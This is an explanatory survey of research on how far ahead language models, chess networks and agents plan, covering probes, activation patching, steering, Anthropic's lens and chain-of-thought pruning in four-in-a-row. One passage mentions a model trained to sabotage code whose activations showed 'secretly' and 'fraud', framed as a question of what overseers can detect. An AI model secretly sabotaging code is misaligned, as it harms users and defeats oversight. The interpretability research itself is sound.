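Results on single tokens and short paths are weak evidence about an agent writing a long report. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, at the break before each paragraph. In one method, they moved the activations into a copy of the model with a blank prompt and had it generate text. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate decoder turned back into text.

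| Basis for the predicted paragraph | Similarity to the real paragraph | At least a related subject |
|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% |
| Activations moved into a blank copy | 0.43 | 43% |
| Linear map from activations | 0.55 | 76% |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 | 99% |

By the similarity measure, both methods did about as well as showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph. They recovered subjects better than details. The linear map matched the real paragraph's details to a moderate depth 3% of the time and the transplanted activations did so 15% of the time, compared with 79% for a model that reread the earlier text. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of the entire response from its starting point, they got the general subject about half the time and little else.

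Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans at a given scale if information about the content can be decoded before the model writes it. By that definition, the counting model plans its entire sequence. They acknowledge that correlations might make a probe appear to detect a plan that isn't there. The blank-prompt comparison can't rule this out, because any activation that carries the topic of the conversation would outperform that baseline.

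Their test of timing is more informative. They used a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, on prompts that asked for one paragraph on each of two topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. Text generated from activations before the paragraph break barely resembled the second topic, with an average similarity of 0.12. Similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. Although the prompt named the second topic from the start, the model seems to have retrieved it when needed rather than kept it ready throughout. An overseer may therefore learn little about later sections from activations early in a response, even when the prompt already determines those sections.

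### Words a model is ready to write

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes a different approach. Its method, the Jacobian lens, needs no labelled examples of what the model wrote later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one token would affect the final layer at that token and all later ones, and average over positions and a thousand prompts:

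$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's output stage gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later.

This method handles the counting model better than an ordinary probe because it holds the text of each prompt fixed. Changing the activations at 4 would affect the prediction of 6, but the prediction after that depends only on the 6 already in the text. The lens would therefore show 6, not 8. It could still pick up a general association, such as the one between formal letters and "faithfully".

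*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a lens that reads words from the activations of Claude models, and some of these words concern later text. The paper reports that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the rhyme word is present in the activations at the start of the line, and swapping it for another word changes the whole line. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. This suggests that the model tracks its progress through a task, which a model that only counted would not need to do.

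The lens also shows intermediate results that the model never writes. When Claude was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in its activations, followed by "seven" in later layers. When the researchers removed the most active of these word-like representations throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning and rhymed worse than a much smaller model. Claude evidently needs these representations for some kinds of forward-looking work.

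None of this measures how many steps ahead a model plans. A rhyme may be only a few words away, and the intermediate results come from a single short calculation. The basic lens also covers only words that are single tokens, and a list of words doesn't show how they fit together. In a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code, the lens's list at the start of a reply included "secretly" and "fraud". Those words should alarm an overseer, but they don't show which line of code the model will tamper with, or whether it has decided.

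Similarly, if "Vienna" and "expensive" appeared on the list while the trip agent was choosing between Friday and Saturday, an overseer would know that the agent had represented something about the sixth booking before making the first. To learn whether this affected the purchase, someone would have to remove those representations and see which ticket the agent bought.

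## Experiments that alter an internal plan

Researchers have altered the activations of models that were writing verse, writing short programs or playing chess, to test whether representations of later events affect what a model does.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one detail. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied it to rhyming couplets. One of their prompts has a first line ending in "fright", and another has the same line ending in "fear". The experiment goes as follows:

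1. The researchers run the model on the "fear" prompt and save its activations.
2. They run it on the "fright" prompt, but at one layer and one token they replace the activations with the saved ones.
3. The later layers continue as normal, and the model writes the rest of the couplet.
4. The researchers count how often the couplet now rhymes with "fear".

In one run, a model that had read "fright" ended the couplet with "someone would appear". Repeating the experiment at every layer and at several tokens shows where the model keeps the information that determines the rhyme.

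Steering adds something to the activations instead of replacing them. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme and 85 with another. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they added the difference at a single token:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}})$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and each $\bar h$ is an average. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 because this worked more consistently than leaving it unscaled.

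These methods provide stronger evidence than a probe, which can find information that the model never uses. If a probe can read the rhyme from a line break but nothing later in the model uses that information, patching the line break will have no effect.

A patch can also change the output by damaging the computation. Ma and Rui checked for this by inserting zeros or activations from a sentence about the weather, and the new rhyme almost never appeared. A patch that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret, because the model may get the same information from another token.

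A patch that changes the rhyme may not show that the model planned it. If researchers patch the word "fright" itself so that the model reads it as "fear", the model may still write the second line up to its last word without having chosen a rhyme, and only then use the patched word to pick one. Better evidence comes from changing something the model has computed, such as a candidate rhyme, and checking whether the words before the rhyme change too.

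### Rhyming couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept. This let them strengthen or weaken the model's representation of individual concepts.

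Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead and dropped the comparison to a rabbit. They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature taken from another poem. This change had an effect only when they made it at the line break, not at any other token.

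The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". When a new word was injected, the model rebuilt the line so that the new ending made sense. With "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about lighting the path of "a lone white rabbit".

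This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a word in advance and write towards it. The 70% figure measures how often the model followed a plan researchers gave it, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. The researchers also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

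Two candidates were active at once, which looks more like a choice between alternatives than most evidence of latent planning does. The experiments don't show how the model settled on "rabbit".

### Stricter definitions of a plan

Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions for latent planning on this study. In their terms, forward planning means that a model's representation of a later word causes the model to write it, and backward planning means that the representation also shapes the words leading up to it. Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but it would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

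In their main test, Hanna and Ameisen had five Qwen-3 models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected ending is "an accountant", so the model needs some idea of the noun before it can choose "an" over the more common "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose "an" correctly more often, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they knew the answer. In a similar test, they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

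In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Removing features like these made models choose "an" less often. On sentences that models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five greatly improved the models' choices, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change made much difference when the right article was "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

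The "accountant" features might have favoured "an" directly, because the two words go together. To test this, the researchers kept all the other features fixed so that only the direct effect remained, and the results were much weaker. So the "accountant" features work largely through other features that prepare the model to write "an".

The same models planned much less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, and the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. This met the forward condition. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made that rhyme no more likely than the original words did, so the backward condition failed. The model seems to write most of the line without preparing its ending, then detect that the line is nearly over and retrieve from the earlier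 text the sound it has to match.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar definition into a partly automated test. The future-token encoding condition requires a feature to promote a token that the model writes later. The precursor influence condition requires that suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one intermediate token, and removes the later token from the output. If a feature affects the later token only at the last moment, they call it improvisation.

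Researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions, and the features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word. A successful rhyme therefore doesn't show that a model planned it.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the model on 60 basic programming tasks that it could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. They excluded cases where the later token was already in the prompt, or where suppressing the feature produced nonsense. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list by the second value in each entry. While generating a comma, it was already promoting the "1" it would write eight tokens later to select that value. When they suppressed the "1" features, the model closed the bracket instead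 of writing the comma, and its program failed.

Before it was trained to follow instructions, the model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one task, it prepared for two formulas and wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the features for the wrong formula led it to the right answer. Training to follow instructions may therefore help a model choose between plans it could already form.

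These conditions can also be met when the model isn't planning. For a task about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the first layer at the word "find". That word comes near the start of the prompt, before the text that says what to find, so the model can't have been planning that formula yet. Suppressing the features did ruin the program, but a program can depend on information that isn't part of a plan.

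### Where a model keeps its rhyme

If a model prepares its rhyme before starting the second line, the line break is a natural place to store it. Ma and Rui looked for the rhyme there in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, and they worked better in larger models. Patching gave very different results. The table shows how often the couplet took the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one token.

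| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on what it had stored at the line break. The other models stored the same kind of information there but used the last word of the first line to produce their rhyme. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

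Patching Gemma-3-27B's activations one layer at a time showed that the rhyme information moves from the last word of the first line to the line break. Up to about layer 30, patching at the last word changed the rhyme. In later layers, patching at the line break did, with the largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of couplets switched to the new rhyme.

Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, and patching the top three had almost none. When they patched all five, using only what those heads had picked up from the changed last word, 57% of couplets took the new rhyme, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

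The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, and the researchers scored only the rhyme, so the results show that Gemma-3-27B uses a stored rhyme but not that the rhyme shapes the rest of the line.

Maar and colleagues tested steering at two positions in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The result for Gemma3 27B agrees with Ma and Rui's.

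Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "pain", it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring". To measure this effect, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. If it completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with a rhyme for "brick" more often than chance, the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. The researchers found this effect in every model.

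Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning exists in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found no strong backward planning in couplets even at 14 billion. Differences between their tests probably explain some of this disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model, so it could produce the rhyme whatever words came before it, and a modest contribution from those words would be easy to miss. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but it doesn't show when the preparation began, because a model would pass even if it selected "night" only just in time to write "in the night".

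Short-range preparation of this kind would fit both sets of results. Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen-3 14B that promoted a specific rhyming word shortly before the model wrote it, often in phrases like "in the night". When they amplified such features partway through ordinary stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase to suit the word.

### Lookahead in game-playing networks

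In a game, researchers can count lookahead in moves and compare it with a known best line of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They switched off the search, so the network chose each move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

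Each player's turn counts as a separate move. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight (move one), Black captures it with a pawn (move two), and White's rook gives checkmate (move three). If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's destination should affect its decision to move the knight.

For each of about 22,500 puzzles, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of the board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, since an alteration that worked through a simple rule of thumb would probably have affected both. They then patched the network's activations on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at a time.

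Patching layer 10 at the destination square of the third move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%, far more than patching almost any other square. One attention head often carried information from that square back to the first move's destination. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single number for this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

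Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer lines of play. In most of the puzzle types he examined, the fifth move's destination affected the first move. The evidence for the seventh move was weaker, and Cruz thinks seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent, is near the network's limit.

Cruz also studied puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. This is better evidence that a network compares possible futures than anything in the rhyme studies, because a change later in one line affected whether the network chose the other. But Cruz says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

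Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that the network solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles that the network got wrong. At each layer, Sandmann and colleagues read off the move the network would have chosen if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the right answer appeared partway through the layers and then disappeared. Patching showed that the network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, and that the future moves still raised the probability of the right answer. But later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it recovered 71.7% of them.

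In these puzzles, the latent horizon was longer than the decision horizon, because the network computed a winning line several moves long but then played a different move. A patching experiment can therefore show that a distant event influences a choice without showing that it determines it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure. The researchers used probes to find its plans, watched the plans form, and then changed them, which changed what the agent did. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. The agent began to form these plans at about the point in training when it began to benefit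 from extra time to compute before acting. The researchers offer this as evidence that such agents can learn to plan, not as a measurement of how many moves ahead they plan.

### How far these results reach

These experiments all examine planning in activations, but they measure distance in different units. The chess studies measure a latent horizon in moves, while the language studies measure how far ahead a model has prepared its own text, which may involve only one real decision.

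| Network | What it prepared for | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | The noun in "an accountant" | The word after the article |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The rhyme "rabbit" | One line of verse, about six words |
| Gemma-2-2B | The "1" in a sorting command | Eight tokens |
| Gemma-3-27B | A rhyme | One line of verse, about eight tokens |
| Leela Chess Zero | Later moves in a winning line | Three moves clearly, five in most puzzle types, seven weakly |

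None of these studies altered a language-model agent's plan for a task with many steps, such as the seven bookings. Other researchers may have tried, but in May 2026 Ma and Rui still listed multi-step reasoning among the things to test next. Hanna and Ameisen say that the models they could study struggle with complex planning tasks, and that suitable tools for larger open models are scarce.

An experiment on the trip agent could follow the same steps as the chess studies. Researchers would run the agent with and without the Vienna surcharge, copy activations from one run to the other just before it chose a flight, and see whether it switched between Friday and Saturday. They would need to patch a token where the agent had combined the surcharge with the fares. Patching the hotel's price list instead would only give the agent different information, much as patching the word "fright" does.

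A bigger difficulty is that an agent's plan has no single word like "rabbit" to trace. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as making a particular recommendation, and working back to the activations that caused it. For the trip agent, that action would be buying a ticket. If the agent had also written "Vienna is expensive on Friday" in its chain of thought, it could still read about the surcharge there after researchers had removed it from the activations at another token, so they would have to change the written reasoning as well.

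## Whether written lookahead drives decisions: the four-in-a-row study

When an agent writes its plan in its chain of thought, researchers can delete part of that text and see whether its decision changes. Chen and colleagues did this in May 2026 with language models playing four-in-a-row, a board game in which psychologists had already estimated how far ahead people look.

### How far ahead people look

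Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four of their own pieces in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square.

To estimate planning depth from people's moves alone, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, built a computer model of a human player. It scores a position $s$ by counting features $\phi_i$ for each side, such as two or three pieces in an open line, and giving each feature a weight $w_i$:

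$$h(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\big(\phi_i(s,\text{self}) - \phi_i(s,\text{opponent})\big)$$

A further factor, $C$, scales the line patterns of whoever moves next, because three in a row wins at once for a player whose turn it is, but the opponent can block it otherwise. The model then chooses a move as follows:

1. It ignores some patterns at random, as an inattentive person might.
2. It scores every legal move, with some random noise, and discards those well below the best.
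3. It follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores the possible next moves at the end of that line, and updates the scores of the earlier moves.
4. It repeats step 3, with a fixed chance of stopping after each round, and then plays the move with the highest score.

The researchers adjusted the model's ten parameters until its choices matched each person's as closely as possible. They defined that person's planning depth as the length of the best line in the fitted model's search, averaged over 5,482 positions. Moves can reveal depth because some good moves look poor until a player has searched. In one position, a version of the model without search rated a losing move above a move that led to a draw, but only through a forced sequence of ten moves. The full model rated the drawing move higher.

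The fitted depths were about four to six moves, counting both players' moves. When 30 people played over five sessions, their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. It also grew among 1,000 users of a mobile version. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 rating points that the 30 players gained to deeper planning, and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns.

The figure of four to six is probably too high. It exceeds what participants reported and what earlier studies found. The fitted model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. A version that stops early gives lower depths. The later moves in a line are also only loosely planned, because noise builds up along the line.

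### Turning reasoning into search trees

Researchers can read a language model's search if the model writes down its reasoning, whereas they have to infer a person's. Chen and colleagues had each pair of 27 models play four games, for a total of 1,404. The 14 models with complete reasoning produced 9,696 usable traces, one per turn.

GPT-5 read each trace and arranged the moves considered in it as a tree. For example, if a trace included a move in the centre with two possible replies by the opponent, and a move near the edge with no reply, its tree would have two branches, one of them two plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). GPT-5 had to leave out moves that weren't named in the trace.

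A person also built trees by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5 found the same maximum depth in 98.6% of them and the same tree in 75%. When the trees differed, it was typically by a single move. GPT-5 missed somewhat more moves at greater depths, but it also added wrong ones there, so its trees weren't noticeably too shallow.

The models' written lookahead in this game was short. Its average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78. In the 140 hand-built trees, about 70% of the moves were candidates for the model's own next move. Because few traces contained much lookahead, the study mostly tests how models use a small amount of it.

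Depth made no detectable difference to win rate after controlling for breadth. But the analysis covered just 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

### Three ways to use a tree

A written tree might influence a move in several ways. Chen and colleagues compared formulas that score positions with the same kind of $h$ but differ in how they pass scores up the tree. The full-tree formula assumes that each player will choose the best continuation for their own side:

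$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the trace goes no further} \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model moves next} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves next} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ stands for each position that the trace considers after $s$. The myopic formula scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores everything later, so $V(s) = h(s)$. The discount formula mixes the two:

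$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the trace goes no further} \\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model moves next} \\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves next} \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the myopic formula, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is the full-tree formula. This $\gamma$ measures how much weight the written continuation gets, whereas the discount factor in earlier sections measures how much the agent values later rewards.

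Suppose a trace considers three moves. The numbers are invented, and the highest score under each formula is in bold.

| Move | Score right after it | What the trace considers next | Myopic | Discount, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | A reply that leaves −5 | **5** | 0 | −5 |
| B | 4 | A reply that leaves 2 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| C | 1 | A reply that leaves −1, after which the model can reach 3; or a reply that leaves 4 | 1 | 1 | **3** |

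Move A looks strongest until the opponent answers it. Move C looks weak, but the model can recover from the first reply and does well after the second, so the opponent can't push the score below 3. Under the discount formula, the model plays A if $\gamma$ is below 0.125, B if it is between 0.125 and about 0.87, and C above that.

Each formula also gives a probability for every candidate:

$$P(s_i) = \frac{e^{V(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{V(s_j)}}$$

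In the example, the myopic formula gives A a probability of 72%, while the full-tree formula gives it about 0.02%. If the model plays A, that move is strong evidence for the myopic formula. The researchers chose the weights in $h$ separately for each language model and each formula, then compared how well the formulas predicted each model's moves.

### What the moves fit

The myopic formula predicted moves better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models with enough data. The myopic formula alone predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree formula alone did so on 512. The best value of $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. By this measure, the models had a decision horizon of about one ply, even though some regularly wrote out three or more.

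The written trees still helped predict moves, as every formula that used them did better than one that ignored the trace and scored every legal move. The list of candidates helped most for models that considered only a few moves, because choosing those candidates had already settled much of their decision.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their method could distinguish the two formulas by generating artificial moves from each and fitting both formulas to those moves. For 12 of the 13 models, the formula that had generated the moves fit them better, whichever formula it was. They also replaced the human-inspired patterns with a more general set of counts, in case the original patterns had favoured shallow play. The myopic formula still fit better than the full-tree one for every model, but $\gamma$ was no longer near zero for three of them: GPT-OSS-120B at high effort (0.21) and medium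 effort (0.44), and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (0.23). Even 0.21 would be enough to change the choice from A to B in the example, so these models may have made some use of deeper moves.

One reason to be careful with the fits is that a good score for the current position can have the same effect as lookahead. Right after the model moves, $h$ already counts any line of three that the opponent could complete next turn. A player who avoids such positions has taken the opponent's next move into account, although the formula classifies that player as myopic. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games.

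Second, the full-tree formula may score well-examined moves too low. Each extra reply considered in a trace can lower a candidate's score but never raise it, because the formula assumes the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the model. If a language model checks its favourite move against five replies and a rival move against none, the favourite may look worse simply because the model examined it more. The model of human play has less of this problem because it scores every legal reply before discarding any. The check with artificial moves can't detect this bias, since it assumes that one of the two formulas is true.

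### Cutting paragraphs out of the reasoning

The pruning experiment avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on a formula. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph in three models' traces by which candidate move it discussed and how many plies ahead it went. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, gave each model its own shortened reasoning, and had it answer within 64 tokens, which left little room to think again.

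The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't just copy its earlier answer. Deleting those paragraphs alone changed at most 2.1% of moves. The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move when the researchers also deleted a whole branch and then put parts of it back.

| Text deleted or put back | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
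|---|---|---|
| Whole branch deleted | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Paragraphs that name only the model's own next move put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Paragraphs that name only the opponent's replies also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The first row shows that the written reasoning affected the move. But the models made the same move without the deleted branch on 40 to 68% of turns, so they often didn't need it. They could still read their description of the board, which often comes before any candidate move and may point out a threat. They may also have recomputed the move in their activations.

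In the second row, the trace contained the candidate move but almost none of the lookahead that followed it, and the models kept at least 95% of their choices. The same was true when the researchers removed the lookahead for a rejected move. If that lookahead alone had stopped a model from playing the rejected move, the model should have switched to it more often.

The third row is less informative than it looks. Chen and colleagues describe it as adding deeper content, but the paragraphs they restored mentioned only the opponent's replies. They still left out any paragraph that combined a move with a reply or reached the third ply. The second row, which also lacked these paragraphs, is the best evidence that they made little difference.

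In both rows, the shallow paragraphs may still contain conclusions drawn from deeper lookahead. Suppose a model examines a move three plies deep and then writes, "So the centre looks strong." That sentence names only the model's own next move, so it would be restored with the shallow paragraphs. The lookahead could then have determined the move through that verdict, even with the deeper text missing. The experiment shows that the models could choose without rereading their lookahead, but not that writing it had no influence on them. To test that, researchers could edit a reply halfway through a trace so that a good line becomes a losing one, then let the model continue reasoning from there.

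### Ignoring lookahead can be sensible

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may reasonably give little weight to their own predictions about distant moves. Transformers may also have trouble passing values back through a tree whose parts are scattered across a long text. The paper's other suggestions are that models may have learned to judge positions by obvious threats, and that nothing in training discourages lookahead they don't use.

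Language models seem to have trouble predicting play. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found leading models unreliable even in simple two-player games with no hidden information. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) scored the continuations models wrote for chess positions against a chess engine's best line. It describes predicting such lines as considerably harder for general language models than spotting captures.

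Forced moves could help separate these explanations. When a player has three in an open line, the opponent has to block, so the next move is easy to predict. A model that ignores its lookahead because the lookahead is unreliable should start using it in such positions, while a model that can't pass values through a tree should still ignore it.

The human comparison also depends on which people the language models are compared with. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), over 1,000 people judged or played 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. A model that looks only one step ahead generally captured how people chose their first moves. It also predicted their judgements of whether a game was fair better than a model that searched about five steps deep. First-time players may be the fairer comparison for the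 language models, because four-in-a-row on this board is probably rare in training data, which is one reason Chen and colleagues chose it. Compared with those players, the language models look less unusual in how they choose moves, though they write out more lookahead than they seem to use.

The figures of 1.78 plies and four to six plies also measure different things. The first counts moves that a model named in writing, while the second comes from a search that nobody wrote down. A fair test would infer both depths from moves alone, or ask people to write out their thinking and extract search trees from that.

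### Other games and newer models

The result comes from one game, and people adjust how far they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave people puzzles that needed between one and eight steps of lookahead, and in each group their first attempts best matched a planner that looked ahead exactly as far as required. In four-in-a-row, it often helps to judge the current position well. The path-finding and shuffling tasks from earlier sections allow no such judgement, and models that wrote out their steps relied on them to get the answer. Language models may therefore have a longer decision horizon on tasks that demand it.

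No one appears to have published a replication of the tree extraction or the pruning in another game, but several studies are relevant to parts of the result. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether one model could identify another's chess move from its explanation. Two models identified the move 68% and 74% of the time when its name was left in the text, but only 7% and 2% of the time when the name and other direct hints were removed, barely better than with the board alone. Asking for a detailed calculation produced longer explanations but didn't make the move easier to identify. This fits the finding that naming a candidate matters more than analysing it, though the two models were poor at chess and may have missed information that a stronger player would have used.

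*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured how a model's choice changed as it reasoned in repeated games where players can cooperate or defect. Against four of five types of opponent, reasoning raised the probability of the best action by 47 to 59 percentage points. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the player's last move, reasoning lowered that probability from 71% to 35%. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection one round later, so a short decision horizon could explain the drop. But the model also recognized this opponent only about half the time, and in one game it twice came close to the right identification while reasoning and then abandoned it.

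Models can also play well with few signs of strategic thinking inside the network. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe. The trained models found a best move in 27 to 76% of positions, versus at most 8% for untrained models that answered in the same format. Their activations clearly represented whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, but only weakly represented threats and forks. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

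Training can probably make written search more useful. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* trained a model to write out a search tree before moving, and reports that search-based planning significantly improved play across chess, Connect Four and Hex. This suggests that language models can probably make some use of a written tree. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking deeper, since a written tree also lets a model compare more moves.

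Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning of models including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. They had to leave out 13 others, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tournament predates GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't extend the analysis to models whose developers publish only summaries of the reasoning, but those developers have the full traces and could run the same pruning experiment.

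## Planning by agents on long tasks

An agent changing a large program discovers much of what it needs to know only after it has started work, whereas a four-in-a-row player sees the whole board before every move. The agent may also need hundreds of actions, far more than the seven steps GPT-5.4 could work out in the path-finding puzzle without writing anything down. Agents therefore keep their plans as text outside the network and revise them after each result.

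### One coding task, stage by stage

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a web shop accept several currencies. The shop stores each price as a number with no currency attached, and code in dozens of files reads those numbers.

| Stage | What the agent does | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Looks through the code and writes a to-do file with six items, from "add a currency column" to "update the checkout page" | The file, and the chain of thought behind it |
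| Act | Completes the first item and runs the shop's tests | The edit, the commands and the test results |
| Replan | Finds that the monthly sales report now fails, and adds a seventh item | Both versions of the file, if the software keeps old ones |
| Delegate | Hands the sales report to a subagent, a separate run of the model with its own instructions and no memory of the earlier work | The instructions and the subagent's closing report, plus its reasoning if the software saved it |
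| Summarise | Nears the limit on how much text it can read at once, and writes a one-page summary that replaces the earlier text | The summary, plus the full history if the software saved it |
| Finish | Works through the remaining items, rereading the file after each | The last edits and a message to the developer |

The agent never has to hold all six items in its activations at once. When it finishes the second item, it reads the third from the file. A short latent horizon therefore does not prevent an agent from working on long tasks, provided that the agent can break them into pieces that each need little lookahead.

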